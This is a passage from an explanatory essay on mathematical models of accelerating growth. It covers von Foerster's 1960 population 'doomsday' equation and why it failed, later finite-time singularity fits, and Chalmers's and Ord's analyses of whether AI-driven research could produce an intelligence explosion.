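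Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, had already fitted this hyperbola and published its date in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*. *Doomsday* begins with fruit flies in milk bottles. Crowded flies compete, so each fly's chances worsen as numbers rise, and the population levels off along a logistic curve. *Doomsday* suggests that humans differ because they communicate and can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be more effective, in which case growth per head increases with numbers.

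They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after removing those they suspected of copying one another, and fitted the curve by least squares. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The data determined all three numbers. The date had an error of ±5.5 years, the exponent had an error of ±0.009, and the data typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. Kremer's equation has an exponent of exactly 1, so the 1960 fit agrees almost exactly with his 1993 mechanism. The decimal .87 in the date corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, and naming the day was a joke, given the 5.5-year error.

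Unlike Kurzweil, von Foerster and colleagues could use logarithmic axes without predetermining the result, because they measured time backwards from a date they had estimated from the data, not from the year they drew the graph. They also claimed that the estimate was stable, and that with the evidence available in his day Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Bellina and colleagues retell this as Charlemagne computing a singularity 300 years ahead of him, which would mean about 1100. In the original, 300 years is his margin of error, so he would have placed the date between about 1730 and 2330.

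The paper's subtitle predicts that population will approach infinity on the condition that it grows as it has for two thousand years. To prevent this, von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would hold births down to a little over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, concludes from this discussion that von Foerster never believed doomsday would come in 2026.

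The date has now passed. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported that population growth had not kept accelerating, and TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the world population at about 8.3 billion. The next table compares the equation with United Nations estimates. Its last column gives the annual growth rate the equation requires in each year, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date.

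| Year | Equation (billions) | United Nations (billions) | Growth rate in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

The equation did well for more than thirty years. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarises an essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, according to whom the equation consistently beat conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), population began to fall behind the equation in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. The two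 accounts hardly differ, since the curves crossed at about that time.

But the law behind the equation failed long before the totals fell below its curve. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, in 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, puts the highest growth rate in human history in the early 1960s. The equation required the rate to keep rising, to 2.9% in 1993 and 3.7% in 2000. Between those two years, the United Nations figures grew by less than 1.5% a year. The totals barely showed the change because population had been above the curve and took three decades to fall back to it. Tests of acceleration should therefore look at the growth rate, since a total can stay close to an accelerating curve for a generation after the acceleration has stopped.

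### Why the fit held and why it broke

Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, says in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* that the equation fits the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century. He attributes the rapid population growth of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality, especially among children. More children survived to have children of their own, so the growth rate rose even though women were not having more babies.

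That process ends once nearly all children survive, because further medical progress can then save very few more. After that, growth can accelerate only if women have more children, and biology limits how many they can have. Ediev concluded that nobody could ever have expected the hyperbola to work as a real forecast. SciTechDaily reports that the global birth rate has in fact fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level.

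In Kremer's terms, the second half of the loop broke. Technology kept improving and could feed more people, but richer people chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer added inventors at the old rate. The first half, in which more minds produce faster progress, may still hold. The failure of the doomsday equation is therefore strong evidence against extrapolating population, but much weaker evidence against the first half of the loop. A defender of the accelerating curve could argue that the extra minds might come from something other than childbirth.

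Birchenall criticizes von Foerster for treating the demographic pattern of his time as a permanent law, and gives a second example. An observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. This example counts against the claim that Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the right date. The 1960 paper assumed that one law had held for two thousand years and calculated how well people at various points could have estimated it, but Birchenall's observer would have relied on data from an earlier acceleration that later faded.

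It is also unclear whether one curve fits the whole record. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. It finds that population grew exponentially at first, by a factor of about 2.7 every 3,000 years, then somewhat faster, and hyperbolically only from around 1700. Extended back to 10,000 BCE, Yakovenko's hyperbola, which would reach infinity in 2030, implies growth of about 0.008% a year, a quarter of the exponential rate he found. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) also dates the start of the modern growth spiral to about 1700, using a different method that assumes human history had to pass six improbable steps. If the hyperbola fits only the period from 1700 to the 1960s, it describes a single episode, and the falling death rates that Ediev points to could explain much of it.

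### Other dated fits

In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted economic output as well as population, and found both compatible with a finite-time singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They did not expect the series to reach infinity either. Kendiukhov quotes them as saying singularities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They knew that population growth had peaked in about 1970, some eighty years before the projected singularity, and interpreted the slowdown as the start of that transition.

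Johansen and Sornette's curve is supposed to hold only until something changes, so no data can contradict it. An ordinary levelling-off could count against it only if they first specified what the new regime would look like.

David Roodman took more care over uncertainty in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a 2020 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He modelled world economic output since 10,000 BCE, with random shocks that carry forward into later years. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories instead of one curve, and the median history reaches infinity in 2047. Bellina and colleagues got 2048 using output from the year 700 to 2018 and no random shocks. Heylighen mentions a date of about 2040 for his own hyperbolic model of innovation.

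| Fit | Data | Date of infinity | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1 to 1958 | 2026.87 | ± 5.5 years |
| Yakovenko | Population, hyperbolic phase from about 1700 | 2030 | |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population, 1000 to 2020 | 2084 | ± 0.6 years |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and economic output | 2052 | ± 10 years |
| Roodman | World output from 10,000 BCE | 2047 (median) | |
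| Bellina and colleagues | World output, 700 to 2018 | 2048 | ± 0.4 years |
| Bellina and colleagues | 27 milestones | 2058 | ± 18 years |
| Bellina and colleagues | 20 milestones | 2016 | ± 3 years |

The three fits to population alone give dates 57 years apart, although the largest stated error is 5.5 years. The stated errors measure only how precisely the data fix the date if the hyperbola is the right curve, not the chance that it is the wrong one. For example, Bellina and colleagues report an error of 0.6 years. They made their curve pass through the population of 2020, and because growth had been slowing for half a century by then, the date moved out to 2084. Their equation still predicts about 120 million additional people in the following year, while the actual increase between 2020 and 2023 averaged about 75 million a year.

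The close agreement on output, 2047 and 2048, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both fits use reconstructions of the same economic history, and for most of that history output depended on the number of people available to work. Bellina and colleagues assume in their model that output grows roughly as the square of population. Much of the acceleration in the output series therefore comes from the population feedback loop that broke in the 1960s.

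At least one fit uses data on artificial intelligence. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a blog post, fits a hyperbola separately to each of five measures, including the amount of text a dollar buys from a language model, the time between releases of leading models, the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour, and the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes. The post chooses a hyperbola over an exponential curve because only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. This choice guarantees a date whatever the data are. A hyperbola also makes little sense for some of the measures, since a share of code cannot exceed 100%.

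### Combinations, patents and the length of a step

A curve is more convincing if a known process would generate it. Bellina and colleagues propose that new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Two ideas allow one pairing, ten ideas allow 45, and if combinations of every size count, they allow 1,023. If a fixed fraction of the possible combinations succeeds, the number of innovations grows explosively, and in continuous time it reaches infinity at a finite date.

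Their explanation of population growth is less persuasive. They treat reproduction as an interaction between pairs, and because the number of possible pairs grows as N², they arrive at Kremer's equation. Doubling a population quadruples the number of possible couples, but it does not make each woman have twice as many children. Kremer's feedback loop through technology explains the N² term without this difficulty.

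Patents provide a more direct test of whether combination leads to runaway invention. The United States patent office has recorded inventions as they arrived, so hindsight cannot shape its list as it can a list of milestones. Bellina and colleagues found that, between 1800 and 2020, the number of patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially afterwards, with no finite-time singularity. The office also sorts patents by codes for particular technologies, and the number of codes grew only linearly until 1980.

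Their combinatorial model can account for this exponential growth. If patents are combinations of codes, their number grows exponentially with the number of codes, so a steady accumulation of codes gives exponential growth over time. Combination therefore produces a singularity only if the supply of codes also accelerates, and in this record it did not. Patent counts are an imperfect measure, because laws change and most patents are worth little. But they are the nearest thing in these studies to a contemporary count of technology, and they have followed a plain exponential for over 150 years.

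Bellina and colleagues also compare a continuous version of their models, in which growth feeds back on itself at every instant, with a discrete version, in which it does so in steps. They argue that real systems are discrete because people and inventions come in whole numbers. The discrete version never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite amount to a finite total.

A hyperbola that starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year reaches infinity in year 10. Computed in one-year steps, the same equation gives only 6.1 in year 10, but about 400 in year 14 and about 26 million in year 16. Using yearly steps removes the infinity but delays the explosion by only a few years, so a planner would have to prepare for much the same thing.

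The result also depends on the steps having a fixed length. To forecast milestones, Bellina and colleagues start from the last one on the Modis list, in about 2015, and use each wait as the length of the next step. They predict further milestones in about 2045 and 2065, and point out that the second falls after the date at which the continuous version breaks down. With their numbers, however, each wait is about two thirds as long as the one before, so the waits (about 30 years, then 20, then 13 and so on) never add up to more than about 88 years. If continued indefinitely, their forecast would put infinitely many milestones before about 2103.

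A stepwise process therefore avoids a finite-time singularity only if its steps cannot keep shrinking towards zero. Human population growth has a limit on how short its steps can get, because children need well over a decade to grow up and have children of their own.

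## The view that self-improving machines would cause the acceleration

A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, but a copy of a trained research machine can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it on. Machines could therefore restart the loop between inventors and inventions that broke when people began to have fewer children. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this kind of loop. It does not require technology to have accelerated in the past, because its supporters predict a new cause of acceleration, which will begin when machines become good enough at designing machines.

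### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because it surpasses people at every intellectual activity and designing machines is one such activity. This shows only that the machine could improve on human designs, but an explosion requires a machine that can improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it is one of the machines that people can design. A better designer than any human could therefore design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

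This reasoning does not specify how large the improvements are or how long they take. Suppose that the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the next 5% more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

Chalmers rebuilt the argument to make such gaps visible. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline, his argument runs:

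1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every line is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He did not define the term to include everything that might prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost trivially true.

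The conclusion is about superhuman intelligence, not speed. To argue for acceleration, Chalmers added the premise that machines beyond the human level will run on much faster hardware, so later steps will take less time. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) instead include speed in their definition of an intelligence explosion, which they describe as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity.

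Chalmers supported his first premise by noting that the brain appears to be a machine, which engineers could in principle simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. They can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, but greater accuracy would not make a perfect brain simulation more intelligent. Chalmers answered that simulated brains on fast hardware could still help researchers find a method of building AI that they could improve.

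The third premise rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% violates it. But the thesis only has to hold until machines reach AI++. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation gains 10%, that takes 49 generations.

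In support of the thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. The comparison shows that a little extra ability can matter a great deal when a discovery is within reach, but not that the next discovery will be within reach too. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) rejects growth assumptions of this kind as scientifically implausible. Chalmers himself called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he thought a lack of will or active prevention was more likely to stop an intelligence explosion. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not attempt it, because a foreign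 power might then build the machine first.

### How the thesis becomes exact

Yudkowsky treats the dispute as one about the returns on reinvested thinking, meaning how much additional intelligence a machine gets from using its intelligence to improve machines. Economists have a standard equation for returns of this kind:

dA/dt = kA^r.

This is the growth rule from Sandberg's survey, where *A* is the machines' capability, *k* is the constant and *r* is the exponent. It replaces Chalmers's "proportionate" with a number that researchers can try to estimate.

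Doubling times show why the threshold is at *r* = 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives a percentage growth rate of kA^(r−1). When *A* doubles, that rate is multiplied by 2^(r−1), so the next doubling takes 1/2^(r−1) times as long as the last.

| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to infinity, in first doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | Never |
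| 1 | 1 | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 14.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

### Machines as the research workforce

What could raise *r* above 1? In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research that made explosive growth look unlikely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

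dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where *A* now stands for technology in general, *L* for the number of researchers and δ for the productivity of each. Two drags slow progress. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. The exponent β is greater than 0, because people find the easiest ideas first and later ones are harder to find, as economists have since documented in many fields. With a constant number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is less than 1. Technology then cannot sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's account, it grew exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew exponentially too.

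Now let machines do the research. Ord describes a 2026 model by the economist Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which AI performs research as well as people do and *A* measures how efficiently it uses computing power. If *C* is the amount of computing power available, the machines do as much work as *L* = *CA* researchers. A twofold gain in efficiency is therefore equivalent to hiring as many researchers again. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

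dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

The exponent on *A* has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. It is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β, even if computing power stays constant.

For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, a fixed human workforce gives an exponent of 0.7, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With machine researchers the exponent is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then enlarges the workforce enough to raise the growth rate by 41%, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by 19%. The rate rises by about 15% overall, and efficiency in the equation reaches infinity in 7.7 times as long as the first doubling takes. If β is 0.6 instead, the exponent with machine researchers is 0.9, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. Automating research would still enlarge the workforce, but progress would then slow from its new level.

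Ord notes that this is strictly a model of an explosion in labour, in which the machines become cheaper to run, and hence more numerous, but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the same machines could also work on improving their intelligence. But the equation does not settle whether a very large number of human-level researchers could produce one superhuman mind, which is the question Good and Chalmers cared about.

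### Earlier models of machines improving machines

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models a research community of human and artificial computer scientists, with its initial size set at 1. In the model, spending on computers enlarges the community, and a larger community reduces the cost of computing faster. Solomonoff assumed that a community that stayed at its initial size would halve this cost every four years, so one twice as large would halve it every two.

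In these equations the community always becomes infinite at a finite date, which depends on spending. If the annual budget could buy a machine workforce as large as the human one at the starting price, this takes about four and a half years. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21 and a half with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback contributes more to growth than the budget does for most of that time.

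Solomonoff's view of collaboration conflicts with Jones's later equation. In an afterthought to his paper, he suggested that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would do much more than *n* times as much science, which in Jones's notation means a λ greater than 1. He reasoned that human scientists exchange ideas slowly in words, while every part of a machine can have rapid access to all the others. Hal Finney took the opposite view of a similar model in a message that Hanson quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999). Finney expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from "friction" in coordinating ever more computers and people. Neither had measurements of machine researchers, because none existed.

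The model that Finney criticized came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If only people add to knowledge, at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also add to it, in proportion to their speed, computer speed follows Moore's law for a long time and then rises to infinity.

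The singularity would come with little warning. If Moore's law doubles computer speed every two years, Moravec's curve is only about 5% above an ordinary exponential nine years before the singularity. Speed is twice the exponential's value two years before, and 3.4 times its value one year before. A forecaster who waited for clear statistical evidence of a departure from the exponential would have only a few years left to act.

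Moravec doubted his starting assumption because much new knowledge merely replaces old knowledge. He had been thinking of independent advances, such as a better sorting method and a better circuit, which multiply each other's benefits. When he weakened the assumption, he found that the singularity still occurs even if computing power grows only as the square of knowledge, but not if it grows in direct proportion.

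Kendiukhov modelled a sudden change of workforce. Human engineers improve AI at a constant percentage rate until the machines match them, then the machines take over the engineering and *r* jumps from 1 to 2. As an illustration, he assumed that processor speed doubles every 18 months and that the human brain is a hundred times ahead. In that case the machines match people after about ten years, and their speed becomes infinite about two years later. However, growth before the switch is exponential whatever happens afterwards, and a suitable choice of *k* makes any assumed level of human intelligence fit the present rate. Present growth is therefore no evidence of what the machines will do when they take over. Kendiukhov hoped that the switch would be gradual, so that growth would start to depart from an exponential while people were still ahead.

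### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With dA/dt = kA^r, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a result of the choice of equation. He replaces the power of *A* with any positive function, so that dA/dt = f(A), and then works out how long the climb to infinity takes. At level *A*, capability rises by f(A) a year, so a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level *A*₀ gives the date of infinity,

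t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from *A*₀ to ∞.

If the integral is finite, its value is the time at which the equation has a singularity. Otherwise there is no singularity, however fast A grows. For f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so the integral is infinite.

The function *A* log *A*, which gives doubly exponential growth, lies between these cases. Its percentage growth rate rises by the same amount with every doubling, instead of by the same factor. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, but the times don't shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. Starting from *A* = 2, the first 1,023 doublings take ten times as long as the first one, and the first million or so twenty times as long.

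Moravec (2003) had found, by experimenting with such functions in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, that a slight change restores the singularity. If the logarithm is squared, giving A(log A)², and *A* again starts at 2, *A* becomes infinite in just twice the time its first doubling takes.

Ord thinks A log A could describe real research. If each of *A* AI researchers contributes in proportion to the logarithm of *A*, because they benefit a little from one another's work, then total progress is proportional to A log A. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil similarly argued that a network's value is the number of users times the logarithm of that number. Ord concedes that the zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in equations like these, and that any duplication of effort could easily push growth out of it.

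The distinction affects what a forecaster can infer from a rising growth rate. If capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, it is growing faster than any exponential. But Ord points out that if the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months, which is finite at every date.

Growth of the A log A type has no singularity, but it still exceeds what any physical quantity could reach. If the first doubling takes two years, it produces more than a thousand doublings in twenty years.

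### Improvement takes place in rounds

In the equations so far, capability feeds back on itself at every instant. In real research, engineers have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build its successor. Ord compares this delay with the one between a loudspeaker and a microphone in front of it. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the howl grows louder in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, but a round of AI development may take months or years.

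He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never changes, no singularity is possible, as in the stepwise models of Bellina and colleagues. Even f(A) = A², which reaches infinity in continuous time, gives only doubly exponential growth in equal rounds. The milestone forecast by Bellina and colleagues also showed that shrinking steps can bring the singularity back. Ord's theorem states exactly when this happens. Let *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

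- the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and
- capability passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

If the rounds' durations add up to an infinite time, only finitely many rounds finish by any date, and capability is still finite then. If capability stays below some level, even infinitely many rounds cannot take it past that level. But if the total time is finite and the rounds raise capability without bound, infinitely many rounds finish within that time and carry capability past every level.

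A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies *A* by 2^A. These lengths add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In another, round *n* lasts 1/n^1.01, which shrinks very slightly faster, and adds only 1/n to capability. The total length is finite, so there is a singularity.

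If both examples start at 1, however, capability in the one without a singularity reaches a 620-digit number after four rounds, while capability in the one with a singularity reaches about 3. The example with a singularity would not reach infinity until about time 100, and at time 50 its capability would be only about 70. The theorem establishes whether the curve has a vertical asymptote, which is a poor guide to how disruptive the growth would be over any period people could plan for.

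### The shortest possible round

The best-known illustration of an explosion has rounds that halve in length. Ord attributes it to Solomonoff, though Solomonoff's own equations are more complicated, and Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Machines that match human researchers take two years to double computing speed. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes half a year, and

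2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

After four years, infinitely many doublings have taken place. Both conditions of the theorem hold.

Suppose instead that no round can be shorter than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The first four doublings still end after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, by which point speed is 16 times the starting value. The next doubling would have taken a month and a half, but it now takes three months, and so does every later one. Speed therefore grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year. It reaches 32 times the starting value at year 4, when it would otherwise have been infinite, and 512 times at year 5.

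The minimum length therefore removes the singularity and leaves very fast growth. Its exact value matters a great deal:

| Shortest possible round | Annual growth once rounds reach it | Speed at year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 16 |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 64 |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 512 |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 262,144 |

If two forecasters disagreed only about whether a round of improvement can shrink to three months or to one month, their forecasts for year 5 would differ by a factor of 512.

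Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades, and developing better methods for the main stage of training might take months. An AI system can redesign the software around it in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He discusses a 2025 proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which AI repeatedly shortens the time needed to train its successor. This could satisfy the theorem if it continued forever, but Eth and Davidson do not suggest that it would, and Ord expects training time to reach a fixed minimum.

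### Where the models stop applying

No model in this family stays valid up to the date when its equation reaches infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and he assumes that something the equation omits will take over before then. Like Sandberg, he replies that a model can still be useful over a limited range. A hyperbola may fit only briefly, but capability could rise by many orders of magnitude in that time.

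Solomonoff took the infinity in his equations as a sign that they break down, and forecast in advance only that the computer science community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. By his cost estimates, those years would begin around 2025 if somebody had by then built machines that could solve problems as well as people. An observer could test the forecast by measuring the community's growth.

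Ord expects an explosion to reach its limits at different times. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a rate set by human work. As machines take over the research, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, making growth faster than exponential. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. The ceiling could be well short of perfect intelligence, because the machines might exhaust what silicon chips or neural networks can do, or lack training data for some skills.

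The period of rising growth rates would then be a transition between two exponentials, and anyone who fitted a hyperbola to it would get the wrong date for a singularity. But Ord also warns that faster progress can be dangerous even if the shape of the curve doesn't change. If machines merely made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

### What researchers would have to measure

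Much of the argument depends on the returns to research effort, specifically whether λ is greater than β once machines do the work. Near the threshold, a small error in the estimate can change the conclusion. With *r* = 1.05, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, and with *r* = 0.95 about 4% more. Researchers would need very precise data to distinguish the two cases over two or three doublings. After ten doublings, when capability has risen a thousandfold, the doubling time has fallen by 29% in the first case and risen by 41% in the second.

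Even an accurate measurement of *r* applies only to the range measured. Whether the integral is finite depends on f(A) at every level, including levels that no machine has reached. Ord therefore treats a measured *r* above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 as limited evidence against one.

Generation time, the length of each round of improvement, is easier to observe and differs from doubling time. If rounds stay equally long but each improves capability by a larger factor than the last, doubling time can fall towards zero without a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for the main stage of training and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Engineers can't infer the shortest possible round from past ones, however, and would have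 to identify the steps that faster thinking does not shorten.

Suppose a twelve-month round consists of nine months of thinking and programming and a training run fixed at three months. Researchers who think ten times faster would finish the round in 3.9 months. Even infinitely fast researchers would need three months, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of four. Experiments also use computing power. In the equation with *L* = *CA*, computing power is only a source of labour, but if the number of researchers doubles while they share the same computers, each can run only half as many experiments. If progress depends mainly on experiments, efficiency gains will raise the growth rate less than the equation implies, unless they also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

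Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the scale chosen for *A*. A chess program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. Nothing about the program determines which scale is right. Chalmers had noticed this problem in his own argument, since a thesis about proportionate increases may hold on one scale of intelligence and fail on its logarithm. Ord shows that the question of whether a singularity occurs depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

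Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. When a system stops making mistakes on a certain type of task, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100%. He makes a similar point about the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR uses, which is based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but might still be worse than a person at learning on the job or at original work.

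Chalmers had addressed this by separating two kinds of capacity. The first, such as programming ability, amplifies itself, because better programmers build better programmers. The second is any capacity people care about, such as scientific or political skill, and it grows explosively only if it rises with the first. He suspected that enough capacities would rise together to make an explosion interesting, but called the extent of the connection an open question. Ord gives a reason to doubt that they would rise together. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

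## The view that progress slows as it advances

Ord's warning that machine performance may level off is part of a wider sceptical view that covers human as well as machine invention. Sceptics give three main reasons to expect a slowdown: growth may approach a ceiling, each improvement may take more effort than the last, and people may need decades to put an invention to use. Any of these could be true without the others, and they count against different claims. A ceiling below human level would rule out superhuman machines, while slow adoption would only delay their effects.

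### Growth towards a ceiling

Theodore Modis compiled one of the milestone lists behind Kurzweil's chart, but he thinks Kurzweil drew the wrong curve through it. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth always turns out to follow an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while grass is plentiful, then more slowly as it runs out. In the logistic law, growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room that remains. If *X* is the quantity, *M* its ceiling and α a constant,

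dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M).

Dividing by *X* gives a percentage growth rate of α(1 − X/M). This rate falls from the start, though the fall is hard to notice at first. It is only a tenth below its original value when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and half below when the quantity reaches half.

Modis then estimates how much growth could remain. Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth seems to shoot upwards. Modis points out that an exponential has no such place, but he accepts the word for the moment when a process begins to seriously affect society. He puts the knee for American oil in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses and producers had pumped about 7% of the eventual total. He puts it at 8% of the ceiling for world population and at about 12.5% for the number of transistors on a chip. On these figures, the ceiling is at most about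 14 times as high as the knee, and he thinks growth of that size would not be alarming.

Three examples cannot establish a limit for every technology, and the forecast for chips has proved inaccurate. Modis expected chips to improve less than eightfold before growth stopped. The last processor on his graph, Intel's Poulson, had about 3 billion transistors, whereas Thorstad puts the best circuits of 2022 at 114 billion, more than 35 times as many. The comparison is rough because Modis counted only Intel's processors, but his ceiling was clearly too low for the industry as a whole. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within ten years, though he allowed for another wave later. Well over half the people in those countries are now online.

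The ceiling also depends heavily on which data the forecaster uses. When Modis fitted an S-curve to world population over the past two thousand years, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75%. His later fit to the years since 1950 levels off at around 9 billion, so the two ceilings differ by a factor of almost 200.

Chislenko remarked that enthusiasts watch whichever quantity is about to peak. Sceptics can argue from this without estimating where the ceiling is. At any time, some quantity is likely to be in the steep part of its S-curve, just before it slows down. People who look for the most dramatic growth will pick that quantity, and if they switch whenever growth slows, they will always have a rising curve to point to. This is a good reason to distrust a prediction of a singularity based on computing growth alone, but it doesn't show when computing will peak or whether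 machines will reach human level first.

### Are the milestones spreading out?

Modis also fitted an S-curve to the milestones themselves. He assumes that a milestone's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the wait until the next one. If all the great milestones are equally important, a short wait means a large change. Using data that he had collected for articles of 2002 and 2003, he combined 302 events from fifteen timelines into 28 milestones, with 2000 as the present year, and fitted two curves to the amount of change per milestone. One was exponential. The other was the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of logistic growth, which rises to a peak and then falls. They gave very different dates for the milestones to come:

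| Milestone | Bell-shaped curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |

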